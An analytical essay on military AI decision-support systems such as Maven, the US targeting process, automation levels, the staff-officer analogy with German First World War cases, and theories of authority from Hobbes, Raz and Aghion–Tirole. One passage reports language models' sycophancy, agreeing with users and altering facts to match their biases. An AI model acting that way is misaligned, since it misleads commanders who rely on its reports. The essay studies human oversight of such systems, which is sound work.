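# Military AI as adviser: when decision support becomes the decision

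## What military decision-support systems do, and where a human decides

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers assessments, rankings or recommendations that a human may accept or reject. Armed forces use such systems to find enemy equipment in satellite images, rank threats, match weapons to targets, route supplies and draft plans. Computers have done some of this work for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The program follows a fixed formula, so the same inputs always produce the same answer. Newer systems use machine learning. Developers train them on large amounts of data instead of writing out the rules, and it is often hard to trace how an input led to an output.

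A decision-support system is an adviser because a human can refuse its suggestions. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) adopt a definition in which algorithms suggest solutions and a human expert accepts or rejects them. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The two can share components. An image-recognition model that draws a box around a tank may feed an analyst's screen or a missile's guidance, but only the missile uses that output to apply force without a person deciding in between.

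Diplomats at the United Nations have concentrated on weapons. Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that this focus has overshadowed uses of AI earlier in the targeting process that may have more influence on who or what gets struck. They use the word "support" because it is the standard term, but they are wary of it because it implies that the software strengthens the human's role in the decision, when in many instances the software appears to weaken that role.

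### Targeting systems: the example of Maven

The best-documented targeting system is the US military's Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes its history. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. At the time, its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, replaced it and remains the main contractor.

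Much of what Maven does is combine drone video, radar, satellite images, intercepted communications, documents and the positions of friendly forces on one map. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Analysts used to consult several disconnected systems, and sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, estimated that his people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Maven's users see a live picture of the battlefield, with yellow boxes drawn by computer-vision models around possible targets. From the same screen, they can confirm the label on a box, compare the aircraft or other units available to strike the target, order the strike and watch the result.

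Maven can save a lot of labour. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of the most efficient targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people, compared with more than two thousand in the Iraq cell. The comparison comes from exercises, and the saving also means that far fewer people handle the same flow of targets.

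Use of Maven has spread quickly. A senior Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Between those months, US forces used Maven to help strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran. Every US combatant command has the system, and the Marine Corps opened it to all its units in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). NATO bought its own version in 2025.

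After partnering with the AI company Anthropic in November 2024, Palantir gave Maven's users access, through its own software, to Anthropic's Claude, a large language model (a model trained on vast amounts of text that can answer questions in ordinary language). Accounts of what Claude does there differ. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use the combined system to generate lists of targets by type, rank them by strategic importance, and produce new lists from damage reports within minutes. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a more modest role, based on interviews with former officials and people familiar with the campaign. He reports that Claude scans and summarises documents, and that language models are a long way from being able to make targeting decisions. If Klare's account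 is right, the system already proposes a choice of targets rather than only informing a choice that someone else still has to make.

Claude's place in the system is unsettled. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, which obliged contractors to remove Claude from their military products. *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban, Clearing Path For Palantir* (Prior, 2026) reported in August that a federal judge had permanently blocked the designation. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have meanwhile agreed to supply models for classified networks, so the function will probably continue even if one supplier leaves.

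### Planning systems

Planning systems deal with a whole operation instead of a single target. A military staff usually prepares several candidate plans, called courses of action, and tests each against the enemy's likely responses. The commander chooses one, and the staff writes the orders to carry it out. Software can help draft the candidate plans, simulate the enemy's responses and turn the chosen plan into a draft order. Kahn and colleagues list generating courses of action among the tasks that current military systems can assist with.

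Less is publicly known about AI in strategic planning than in targeting. Nadibaidze and colleagues found few details as of September 2024, and much of what has appeared since comes from experiments and vendors' demonstrations. In a demonstration that Palantir published in 2023, an analyst asks an AI assistant about battlefield conditions, receives several proposed courses of action, and uses the same window to start parts of the chosen plan. The demonstration showed capabilities that Palantir was planning rather than ones already in service.

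The two families are now converging on one platform. Palantir's documentation lists planning among Maven's basic functions. In September 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described work to add supply chains, budgets, force readiness and simulation, as Defense One reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The two families also increasingly share a vocabulary, which can mislead. When Stanley talks of Maven "coming up with a course of action", he means choosing the unit, munition and direction of attack for a strike on one target. A commander choosing between campaign plans is making a different kind of decision.

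### One target, from sensor to strike

The formal steps of American targeting are published in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). The Joint Targeting School was still teaching the same sequence in August 2026, according to its *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026). Suppose a drone films trucks unloading at a warehouse that may hold missiles.

**Detection.** Software does most of the initial detection. A computer-vision model finds and labels the trucks in the video and can count them. An analyst is responsible for reviewing the labels and confirming or correcting them.

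**Identification.** Someone has to establish what the warehouse is and what it does for the enemy. Maven puts intercepted communications, older imagery and written reports about the site side by side, and a language model can summarise the reports. Analysts then open an electronic folder for the site's intelligence, planning and legal information, which later reviewers will rely on.

**Nomination.** The warehouse becomes a candidate when a headquarters or an agency puts it forward. According to Klare, software can also generate and rank candidates at this stage. The formal nomination still comes from people: component commanders (the heads of the air, land and naval forces under a joint commander), national agencies or the joint commander's staff.

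In **target vetting**, intelligence agencies check whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make this optional. A commander can request it when there is a high risk of misidentifying a site, or when the site may serve both civilian and military purposes. The Joint Chiefs' reason is that the agencies have limited capacity, and vetting every target would leave too little attention for the riskiest ones. The commander keeps the authority to strike even if the agencies' answer is unfavourable.

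**Legal review.** Before the warehouse can go on the list of valid targets, a validation board or similar body must confirm that striking it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may fire. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises, and the joint commander is ultimately responsible for the result. Nadibaidze and colleagues list assessing the lawfulness of potential targets as one possible use of AI systems.

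**Weapon pairing.** Planners work out which weapon, and how many, would produce the effect they want, and have long used computer models of blast and penetration to do so. Maven adds an algorithm that proposes and ranks the units able to carry out the strike, and its users can compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. Trained and certified staff normally estimate the likely harm to civilians and civilian property. The Joint Chiefs state that where a strike may hurt civilians, commanders may not rely on a numerical process alone to decide whether to authorise it or refer the decision to a higher authority. If the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

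**Approval.** The joint commander or a delegate approves, rejects or amends the prioritised list under command authority, the legal power to decide and give orders. The commander works from this list and a briefing on the reasoning behind it, so the commander's judgement of any one warehouse depends heavily on what the staff and its software have already done. Orders then go out to the units. Former officials told Albergotti that when targets are chosen long in advance, human reviewers check them again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

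This process takes time. If the drone had instead found a missile launcher on a road, the military would use dynamic targeting, a shorter sequence for targets found too late for the regular plan: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Validation, weapon pairing, the estimate of civilian harm and the decision to strike all fall within the "target" step, and staff may work on them in parallel. Commanders can also delegate the decision to whichever subordinate headquarters has the best information. Where one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, the Joint Chiefs allow for a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process". Albergotti's sources say the American military currently uses AI in targeting mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. If they are right, staff have the least time to check the software's output in the cases where they use it most.

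### How much automation still counts as advice

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have a standard ten-level scale for describing such arrangements. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew it up in 1978 for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, and Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a revised version in 2000. In slightly simplified wording, it reads as follows.

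| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing among those few, and acting |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Accepting or refusing it, and acting |
| 5 | Carries out the recommended option if the human approves | Approving or refusing |
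| 6 | Acts unless the human vetoes within a set time | Vetoing in time |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human | Learning of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its program calls for it | Nothing assured |
| 10 | Acts alone | Nothing |

"Adviser" describes systems at levels two to four well and can stretch to level five, where nothing happens until a person agrees. It no longer fits at level six, because a person who does nothing has in effect consented. Maven's ranking of strike units belongs at about level three. When an officer picks a unit and orders the strike from the same screen, this is close to level five. Both still count as advice. The United States and some other countries have policies that require human oversight of the use of force.

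Parasuraman and colleagues also separated four functions that a system can automate to different levels: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Calling a system an "adviser" tends to obscure these differences. Maven is far more automated in the first two functions than in the last two. An analyst who validates the yellow boxes is checking what the model flagged. Footage in which the model flagged nothing may get no human attention, and whoever later approves an action cannot take account of a school or a launcher that never appeared on the screen.

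The scale also classifies the procedure without measuring how carefully the officer follows it. An officer who spends an hour on a recommendation and one who approves it within seconds are both at level five, as long as each could have refused. When a commander approves a recommendation they were free to reject, who has actually decided? What evidence about the time spent, the checks made and the recommendations refused would show that the system had become the decision-maker?

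## The comparison with a staff officer

Commanders approved plans written by other people long before they had computers. A general who signs a long operation order has usually drafted little of it, but few soldiers would say that the majors who drafted it ordered the attack. Defenders of military AI see approving a machine's recommendation as no different. In their view, the software joins the staff in analysing and recommending, and the commander still decides and answers for the result.

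The comparison has strengths. Armies have used this division of labour for about two centuries and have rules for it. Officers also know from experience how to handle a subordinate whose work is useful but sometimes wrong.

### Staff authority and command authority

The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) distinguishes commanders from staff officers by the commander's legal authority to enforce orders. A staff officer has only staff authority, the limited power to prepare, recommend and coordinate on a commander's behalf. The commander grants this power and can extend it. According to an older Army manual reproduced in *Staff Positions* (2014), titles such as "assistant chief of staff" generally reflect how much authority the commander has delegated.

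Under U.S. Army doctrine, commanders make the key decisions but "are not the only decision makers". Trained and trusted staff members make routine decisions within the commander's intent, which leaves the commander free for the important ones. The doctrine is therefore more permissive than the slogan that staffs advise and commanders decide. A staff officer may make any decision the commander has delegated, but the commander cannot delegate accountability for it.

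An older ideal of staff work leaves the commander very little to do. In *The Doctrine of Completed Staff Work*, a memorandum for the US Army's Provost Marshal General, Lerch (1942) told staff officers to study a problem, choose the best action they had considered, and present only that one, in finished form, without troubling the chief with questions or long explanations. "Your chief merely approves or disapproves," Lerch wrote. Military and civilian organisations have reproduced the memorandum many times since.

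On the ten-level scale of automation, Lerch's chief is at level four or five. Lerch thought this gave the chief more freedom and did not turn the staff officer into the commander. This is the best evidence the defenders have. If signing a colonel's finished work counts as a decision, it is hard to see why signing finished work produced by software should not.

But Lerch relied on two protections. The chief could ask for an explanation at any time, and before handing in the paper, the staff officer had to ask himself whether, as chief, he would sign it and stake his professional reputation on its being right. The chief could sign quickly because a competent person had already decided he would be willing to sign the paper himself.

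### Who uses the comparison, and for what

Some advocates want AI to take over much of the staff's work so that headquarters can shrink. *AI is about to reshape command structures*, a Defense One article by a scholar and Army reserve officer who led CSIS research on the question, makes this case. It argues that the structure of military staffs has changed little since Napoleon, but that staffs have grown so large that they are slow to coordinate and easy to hit, as Russian command posts in Ukraine have shown. AI agents, software that pursues a goal through many steps on its own, could combine intelligence, draft plans and generate courses of action for a much smaller team. The CSIS researchers preferred a design that keeps humans in the loop and plans continuously, with the agents offering the commander a changing set of options.

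Ambitions for military AI have grown quickly. In *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning*, Jensen and Tadross (2023) described Hermes, an experimental language model that Marine Corps students used to ask questions about economics, geography and enemy doctrine. They insisted that such a model augments the warrior without replacing him, and that people still had to look for its errors. In the comparison with a staff officer, software joins a staff. But when a headquarters cuts its staff because it has AI agents, the software also replaces some of the people who would have checked its work.

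Champion (2025), a lieutenant colonel in the US Army, uses the comparison in *How to Become the AI-Empowered Iron Major* as a rule for checking a language model's work. Champion describes an overworked staff officer who gives a model the transcript of a meeting and a pile of alerts after six in the evening. The model returns a summary, a list of tasks and a briefing slide. The officer spot-checks them "just like you would any junior staff officer's work", makes small edits and is finished by 6.15.

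This is sensible advice for an officer who attended the meeting, but Champion also recommends the method for meetings the officer missed. In those cases, a spot-check can reveal an implausible claim but not a decision the summary left out. Champion's suggestions also go beyond clerical work and include a sample prompt for three courses of action for structuring a new Western Hemisphere Command.

Chinese researchers have applied the description to a system for battalions, units of several hundred soldiers. CW Pakistan, a defence news site, reports on a paper of 12 March 2026 by a team led by Bo Huang at the National University of Defense Technology. The system combines language models with live battlefield data, picks out the most serious dangers and identifies what the commander still does not know. The site likens this to the thinking of a highly experienced staff officer. According to The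 Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation*, the system made decisions 43 per cent faster than experienced commanders in simulated amphibious assaults, and identified relevant information with more than 90 per cent accuracy. These are odd measurements for an assistant, because a staff officer would naturally be tested against other staff officers, and on this account the researchers compared the system with commanders on how fast it made decisions.

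The adviser label has a political use in China as well. *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* (Chen, 2024) reports that the country forbids AI to lead its armed forces. Researchers at a National Defence University college had nonetheless given a "virtual commander" supreme authority in computer war games, but they confined it to the laboratory because of the ban, not because of any technical limit.

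Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, argues that the Chinese military may no longer be able to keep the promise its newspaper has made for years, that humans will stay in command. Lim reports that only two of the seven members of the Central Military Commission, the body at the top of the Chinese military, remain in place. According to a count War on the Rocks published with Lim's article, the number of the newspaper's articles explicitly asserting the human commander's final authority rose from 45 to 153. The newspaper's articles are good evidence that the leadership cares about the principle, but they reveal little about what happens in a command post.

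### How far an AI system resembles a staff officer

A commander who doubts a staff officer's plan can ask for the reasons behind it, and language models can answer questions too. With *COA-GPT* (2024), an early research system, staff supplied the details of a mission, received several courses of action and revised them in conversation until they settled on one. Champion adds that the software does not get tired or annoyed, however often an officer asks. But when a model explains a recommendation, it generates more text, which may not match the computation that produced the recommendation.

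Defenders can fairly reply that people also struggle to explain their judgments. A U.S. Army manual includes a remark by the psychologist Gary Klein that people often cannot describe the patterns they have noticed. But this reply only helps with language models, which users can at least ask for an explanation. An analyst who wonders why a computer-vision model has drawn a yellow box around a truck cannot ask it for a reason and must go back to the picture. AI can therefore partly account for its advice, and a commander does better to check the evidence than the explanation.

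Knowledge of the unit is harder to replace. In December 1950 General Matthew Ridgway left a staff post in Washington to take over the US Eighth Army in Korea. He already knew almost all its senior commanders personally, and he planned to visit each one to judge their resolve before deciding whether to hold or attack. Software may store more facts about fuel, losses and positions than any officer could remember, but it has no comparable knowledge of the people.

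Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, draw on wargames at the US Army War College to argue that good commanders have an emotional bond with their troops that automated tools cannot replicate. They report that language models lacked reliable memory beyond the limited text they could process at once, but concede that the technology has improved since those tests. Defenders of AI advisers can add that a newly posted staff officer does not know the unit either.

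Over several months, a commander learns that one staff officer always overestimates the enemy and another never admits to a supply problem. A commander can learn a program's tendencies in the same way, but a software update may suddenly change them.

A good staff officer also raises objections. The U.S. Army wants officers who tell a commander "what they believe, not what the commander wants to hear". Language models will criticise a plan if asked, but they also tend to agree with their users, a fault known as sycophancy. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the Chinese military's newspaper called for action against models that alter facts to match a user's biases.

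Defenders of AI advisers can reasonably reply that people flatter their superiors too, often because they want promotion, a motive software lacks. A headquarters can also assign an AI agent to play the enemy and look for weaknesses in every plan, as the CSIS researcher proposes. Jensen and Tadross open their article with a fictional major who uses a model's analysis to challenge a colonel's favourite plan.

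In their story, however, the model only supplies figures. The major makes the objection and risks angering the colonel, who ignores her. Criticism that a headquarters has ordered in advance is useful, but a commander learns less from it than from a protest by an officer who usually agrees. Someone also has to think to ask for it. In one War College exercise on a Chinese cyberattack, the students overlooked Taiwan and the model did not mention it. AI can therefore do only part of a staff officer's job of objecting, and mostly when asked.

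An AI system has no career and no court can punish it, so neither Lerch's test of staking one's reputation nor the disciplinary action that a negligent staff officer might face applies to it. The defenders reply that these burdens fall on the people who use the system. Champion reminds officers that the product still has their name on it. Wilcox and Metcalf, who are much more critical of AI planning, agree that the person who briefs a plan is responsible for the consequences. They add that staff should stop using the software whenever it begins to erode their understanding of the plan.

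This reply restores Lerch's protection only if the officer who signs has done enough of the work to vouch for the plan. An officer who signs a long plan after a quick look accepts a personal risk but gives the commander little assurance that the plan is sound. The companies that supply the software have reputations and contracts to lose, which may encourage them to build reliable systems in general, but this is a weak substitute for a named officer who will suffer if tomorrow's plan is wrong.

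Software also works faster than a human officer, which is one of the main reasons armies want it. Lerch expected an officer to study, write, restudy and rewrite before the chief saw anything, and that slow process limited how many papers reached the chief. AI speeds up the drafting, but the chief still reads at the same pace.

Defenders see this as a gain for the commander. Defense One's contributor expects staffs to use the time they save on slides to ask "what if" questions. *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* argues that AI can condense battlefield information while preserving the autonomy of frontline commanders. Wilcox and Metcalf fear that commanders will instead lose control of processes that move faster than they can follow. Much depends on whether staffs use the saved time to check their plans or to produce more of them.

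### When staff officers commanded

The comparison reassures people because they assume that human staff officers only advise. The history of the German army, whose general staff became a model for other armies, gives reason to doubt that.

In early September 1914 the German armies invading France were fighting on the river Marne, east of Paris. A gap had opened between the two armies on the right wing, First Army under Alexander von Kluck and Second Army under Karl von Bülow, and British and French troops were advancing into it. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, had poor communications at his headquarters in Luxembourg. On 8 September he sent Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, the head of his foreign intelligence section, to tour the armies by car with only oral instructions.

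Hentsch spent that night at Second Army's headquarters, where he and Bülow discussed a withdrawal. Bülow ordered it the next morning. Around midday Hentsch reached First Army and spoke to its chief of staff, Hermann von Kuhl, who protested that his army was winning its own battle. Hentsch, a lieutenant colonel with no command of his own, replied that Second Army was already falling back, and invoked full powers from Moltke to order First Army to retreat as well. He never spoke to First Army's commander, Kluck, who accepted the decision when Kuhl brought it to him.

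The extent of Hentsch's authority has been disputed ever since. Moltke maintained that he had authorised Hentsch only to tell First Army which direction to take if it had to retreat. An official inquiry, held in 1917 at Hentsch's request, cleared him. It found that he could give binding orders if the right wing had already begun to withdraw, and that it had. After the war many German officers blamed Hentsch for throwing away a victory. Holger Herwig's 2009 history of the battle places more of the responsibility on Bülow, whose own decision to withdraw left First Army exposed. If Herwig is right, Hentsch mostly spread a decision that a commander had already made, although that commander was not First Army's own.

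Hentsch's mission was exceptional, but powerful chiefs of staff were common. In the Prussian and later the German army, a chief of staff shared responsibility for the commander's decisions and had his own line of communication to the General Staff. The arrangement suited an army that gave high commands to princes. When Crown Prince Wilhelm took over Fifth Army in 1914, his father the Kaiser told him to do whatever his chief of staff, Konstantin Schmidt von Knobelsdorf, advised. The story comes from the crown prince's memoirs, and he had reason to shift blame for Verdun.

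The high command's own behaviour is better evidence. When Second Army lost ground at the start of the Battle of the Somme in July 1916, Moltke's successor, Erich von Falkenhayn, dismissed the army's chief of staff and left its commander in place.

Erich Ludendorff is the most famous case. In August 1914 the German high command picked him to rescue the campaign in East Prussia, but he was too junior to command an army, so it made him chief of staff and brought Paul von Hindenburg out of retirement to command. Two years later the pair took over the whole German war effort. Hindenburg became chief of the General Staff, formally the Kaiser's adviser, and Ludendorff became his deputy, having insisted on joint responsibility for decisions. The Kaiser was still formally in command, but he had little control over operations, and Ludendorff directed most of them.

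Historians disagree about how much this left to Hindenburg. An older view is that he was a figurehead who supplied a calm manner and a famous name. Wolfram Pyta's 2007 biography argues that Hindenburg was a capable political operator who deliberately left the military detail to Ludendorff while guarding his own prestige and influence. Ludendorff lost his post in October 1918 while Hindenburg kept his, which fits Pyta's account fairly well. But Pyta does not credit Hindenburg with planning the operations. On either reading, Hindenburg usually signed orders that someone else had worked out.

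These cases show that an adviser's lack of formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, does not establish who decides in practice. Ludendorff never held supreme command, but that does not mean his superiors determined what the army did. Similarly, calling an AI system an adviser does not establish that the commander determines what is done. To find out, one has to look at what the commander knew, how often the commander refused the advice, and what would have happened after a refusal.

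If the crown prince's account is accurate, he followed his adviser because a superior had told him to, whether or not the adviser was ambitious. Defenders might answer that software lacks the ambition or forcefulness of Hentsch and Ludendorff, but an army could unintentionally create the crown prince's relationship with software, for example by asking officers to justify every recommendation they reject and none that they accept.

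Despite its failures, the German arrangement put trained professionals beside commanders who owed their posts to birth, and it won battles. The army also held staff officers responsible for decisions they shared in, and removed them when things went badly. No army can hold an AI system responsible in this way, so a commander who defers to software, as the crown prince said he deferred to Knobelsdorf, has no chief of staff to share the blame.

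## Advice, formal authority and real authority

Ludendorff was formally an adviser, but he directed most of the war. Judging whether software could end up in a similar position requires knowing what makes something advice and how an adviser can control a decision without the right to make it. Philosophers have written a good deal about advice and command, and economists have a simple model of how control passes to an adviser.

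### Command and counsel

In *Part II* of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes complains that people confuse commands with counsel, his word for advice, because speakers phrase both the same way. A general and a doctor can each say "Do this." Hobbes distinguishes the two by the reason for acting. Someone giving a command expects others to act simply because he wills it, while someone giving counsel argues that the action will benefit the listener.

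Hobbes concludes that people can be obliged to obey a command but never to follow counsel, because anyone who ignores good counsel is the one who suffers. This reason fits war poorly, since a commander who ignores a warning is often not the person who dies. Hobbes allows one exception, which is that counsel becomes a command if someone has promised in advance to follow it.

A headquarters that makes officers justify rejecting recommendations, but not accepting them, comes close to promising to follow them. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) compares an organisation where employees must justify overriding an AI's recommendations with one where staff can question the same recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. Employees may even have to follow a system they distrust.

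Hobbes also holds that a counsellor must make the consequences of an action evident to the listener, using sound reasoning and plain language, as briefly as the evidence permits. A target shown on a screen with a score and no supporting evidence falls well short of this standard. Hobbes is suspicious of advisers who urge instead of reasoning, and an alert that flashes and counts down would deserve the same suspicion.

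Hobbes does, however, value technical advice where there are infallible rules, as in the geometry of engines and buildings. There he prefers the person who knows the rule to all the experience in the world. If no such rules exist, he prefers the person with the most experience of that kind of business. By this standard, a commander can safely take a program's figure for an aircraft's range on trust, but has much less reason to trust software that labels a warehouse a missile store.

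### When a recommendation replaces the reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the most influential modern account of what it means to treat someone as an authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised 2025) begins by separating two kinds of authority: a doctor's diagnosis is a reason to believe something, while an order is a reason to do something because of its source, whatever it requires.

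Raz adds that an order pre-empts other reasons instead of joining them. Suppose a manager gives an employee one task, and the employee thinks another would be more efficient. If the manager has authority over the matter, the employee does not weigh efficiency against the order. Other reasons, such as the danger or immorality of the task, may still count if they lie outside the manager's authority. In *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, Owens quotes Raz's summary that authority "removes the decision from one person to another".

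A system described as an "adviser" can function as a commander. Suppose an officer receives a recommendation to strike a warehouse. If the officer studies the images and reports, and treats the software's assessment as one consideration among several, the recommendation is advice. If the officer approves the strike only because the system recommended it, the recommendation has replaced all those other reasons, as an order would. The officer had no duty to comply and could have refused, so the officer kept the right to decide, but the system's recommendation determined the decision.

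### Why deference can be reasonable

Raz would not necessarily criticise this officer. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's. His answer, the normal justification thesis, is that people should accept an authority if they are likely to act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by weighing those reasons themselves. The directives must also be based on those reasons.

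The officer wants to destroy missile launchers and spare lorry drivers. If software tells launchers from lorries more reliably than a tired human does, an officer who insists on judging every image personally will kill more lorry drivers. Raz developed his theory partly in reply to Robert Paul Wolff, who held that a rational person must always act on their own moral assessment. Raz held that a person can use their own judgement to conclude that someone else's is better.

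The justification for deferring varies by subject, so an officer might have good reason to defer to software on vehicle types but none to defer on how many civilian deaths an attack could justify. Raz also makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. The encyclopedia's example is choosing a present for a parent, which a friend might do better. Opponents of handing lethal decisions to machines could argue that killing belongs in this category for much graver reasons, and that a person should decide even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

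The main objection to Raz is that ignoring the facts of the case in front of you seems irrational. An officer who defers will sometimes follow a bad recommendation. To catch it, the officer would have to examine each case, which deference was supposed to make unnecessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz replies that people should depart from a directive only when it is clearly wrong and should not re-examine the other cases.

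This reply is good when mistakes are easy to see, but much weaker when they don't show on the screen. An officer who notices a red cross on the roof of a supposed launcher can stop the strike without redoing the analysis. But if a warehouse became a clinic after the last intelligence report, a recommendation to strike it will look the same as a sound one.

Raz also requires that people be able to know that an authority deserves their deference, and Placani bases her criticism of his theory on this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. The condition is hard for military software to meet, because a commander needs to know how the system has performed in similar cases and cannot know this without learning what earlier strikes actually hit.

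Stephen Darwall uses the example of a financial adviser to raise a different difficulty. A client may do better by following the adviser's instructions than by choosing investments alone, so Raz's test seems to give the adviser authority. Yet the adviser has no standing to demand compliance or to hold the client to account for ignoring the advice. Raz replied that a person can have a duty to follow a directive without anyone having a right to demand it. The title of Himma's *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right* expresses a doubt similar to Darwall's. Whoever is right about duties in general, military software is in much the same position as Darwall's adviser, because people may defer to it for being right more often without giving it a right to command.

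*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) argues that users may begin to defer to a system they see as highly competent, and so give it authority that nobody has formally granted.

### The Aghion–Tirole model

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In companies, for example, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate it, and those executives often approve whatever projects their divisions send up. The paper explains the gap between formal and real authority by who has the information. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but has little reason to do so when the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things.

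The model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and an agent, who investigates and advises. Here the principal is a commander and the agent is a staff officer. They have several possible plans, which look identical at the start. One plan is best for the commander. The best plan for the officer may be a different one, perhaps because it helps the officer's career or requires less work. Some plans are so bad that neither would choose a plan at random. They can also do nothing, which is worth zero to both.

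Both people then investigate. The commander has probability E of learning what every plan would bring, and otherwise learns nothing. The same is true of the officer, with probability e. Each can raise their own probability, but doing so takes increasing effort. The officer then makes a recommendation and the commander decides.

A commander who has discovered the facts picks the best plan and does not need the officer's recommendation. If only the officer has discovered them, the commander accepts the officer's proposal, because on average it is better than doing nothing and much safer than a guess. If neither has, the officer admits it and the commander does not act. The officer therefore has real authority when only the officer has discovered the facts. The probability of this is (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that the commander discovers them and e is the probability that the officer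 does.

Suppose the officer is very good, with e = 0.9, and the commander's chance of being informed falls from 0.8 to 0.1.

| Outcome | E = 0.8 | E = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The commander is informed and chooses | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Only the officer is informed, and the proposal goes through | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Neither is informed, and nothing happens | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The officer's real authority rises from 0.18 to 0.81, although the commander has the same legal power in both columns and could overrule the officer every time.

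How much the commander loses depends on how closely the two people's aims agree. Aghion and Tirole write B for the value to the commander of the best plan, and α for the fraction of it that the commander can expect from the officer's favourite plan. Before subtracting the cost of the commander's own investigation, the commander can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

If B is 100 and α is 0.9, the fall in E lowers the commander's expected result only from 96.2 to 82.9. If α is 0.5, the result falls from 89 to 50.5. Losing control to an adviser therefore does the commander much more harm when their aims differ.

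The same formula explains why commanders check good advisers less. A commander who becomes informed gains (1 − αe)B, the difference between the value of the best plan and what the adviser would deliver on average. With α and e both at 0.9, this gain is 19. If e were only 0.3, it would be 73. A sensible commander stops checking when the extra effort would outweigh the extra gain, and reaches that point sooner with a good adviser, so light checking is not proof of laziness.

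### Overload and urgency

To study overload, Aghion and Tirole give the principal many subordinates, each with a separate proposal. The principal's burden depends on the total attention given to the proposals, and each additional unit of attention adds more to that burden than the last. If the number of proposals grows but their quality and importance stay the same, the total attention worth giving doesn't change, so the principal has to divide it among more proposals. In the example above, eight times as many proposals would reduce E from 0.8 to 0.1.

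The commander can give some cases more attention than others. Aghion and Tirole mention other solutions to their equations in which the principal concentrates on some subordinates and leaves the rest alone. The Joint Chiefs do something similar when they reserve target vetting for the riskiest cases. This protects those cases, if someone has identified them correctly, and increases the adviser's real authority over the rest.

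Economists applied this reasoning to machines before language models became common. Gans (2017), in the slides *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, used the phrase "real machine authority" for control that passes to a machine when a person has to monitor too many situations and judges each one less well. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats the same limit as a design question about how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. For a targeting cell, that number depends on how many minutes a person needs to judge each proposal.

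Urgency has a similar effect. In another version of the model, the principal starts checking only after the proposal arrives, and delay shortens the time in which the project has value. The less time there is, the less carefully the principal checks. If the adviser's aims are close enough to the principal's, the principal approves without checking at all. Aghion and Tirole had in mind products that would soon become obsolete, but a commander faces the same kind of pressure when a missile launcher may drive away within minutes.

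### Where the model fits software badly

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) observes that these theories of delegation largely predate modern AI and do not consider an adaptive, probabilistic model as one of the parties. This mismatch makes some of the delegation model's conclusions too reassuring and at least one not reassuring enough.

Unlike a staff officer, who may favour a plan because it leads to promotion, targeting software gains nothing from a strike. Hobbes thought a ruler's counsellors were always suspect because they had interests of their own, unlike the objects a person sees and touches. Software is more like the objects in this respect. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a choice between a human agent and an AI whose choices may be better aligned with the principal's wishes.

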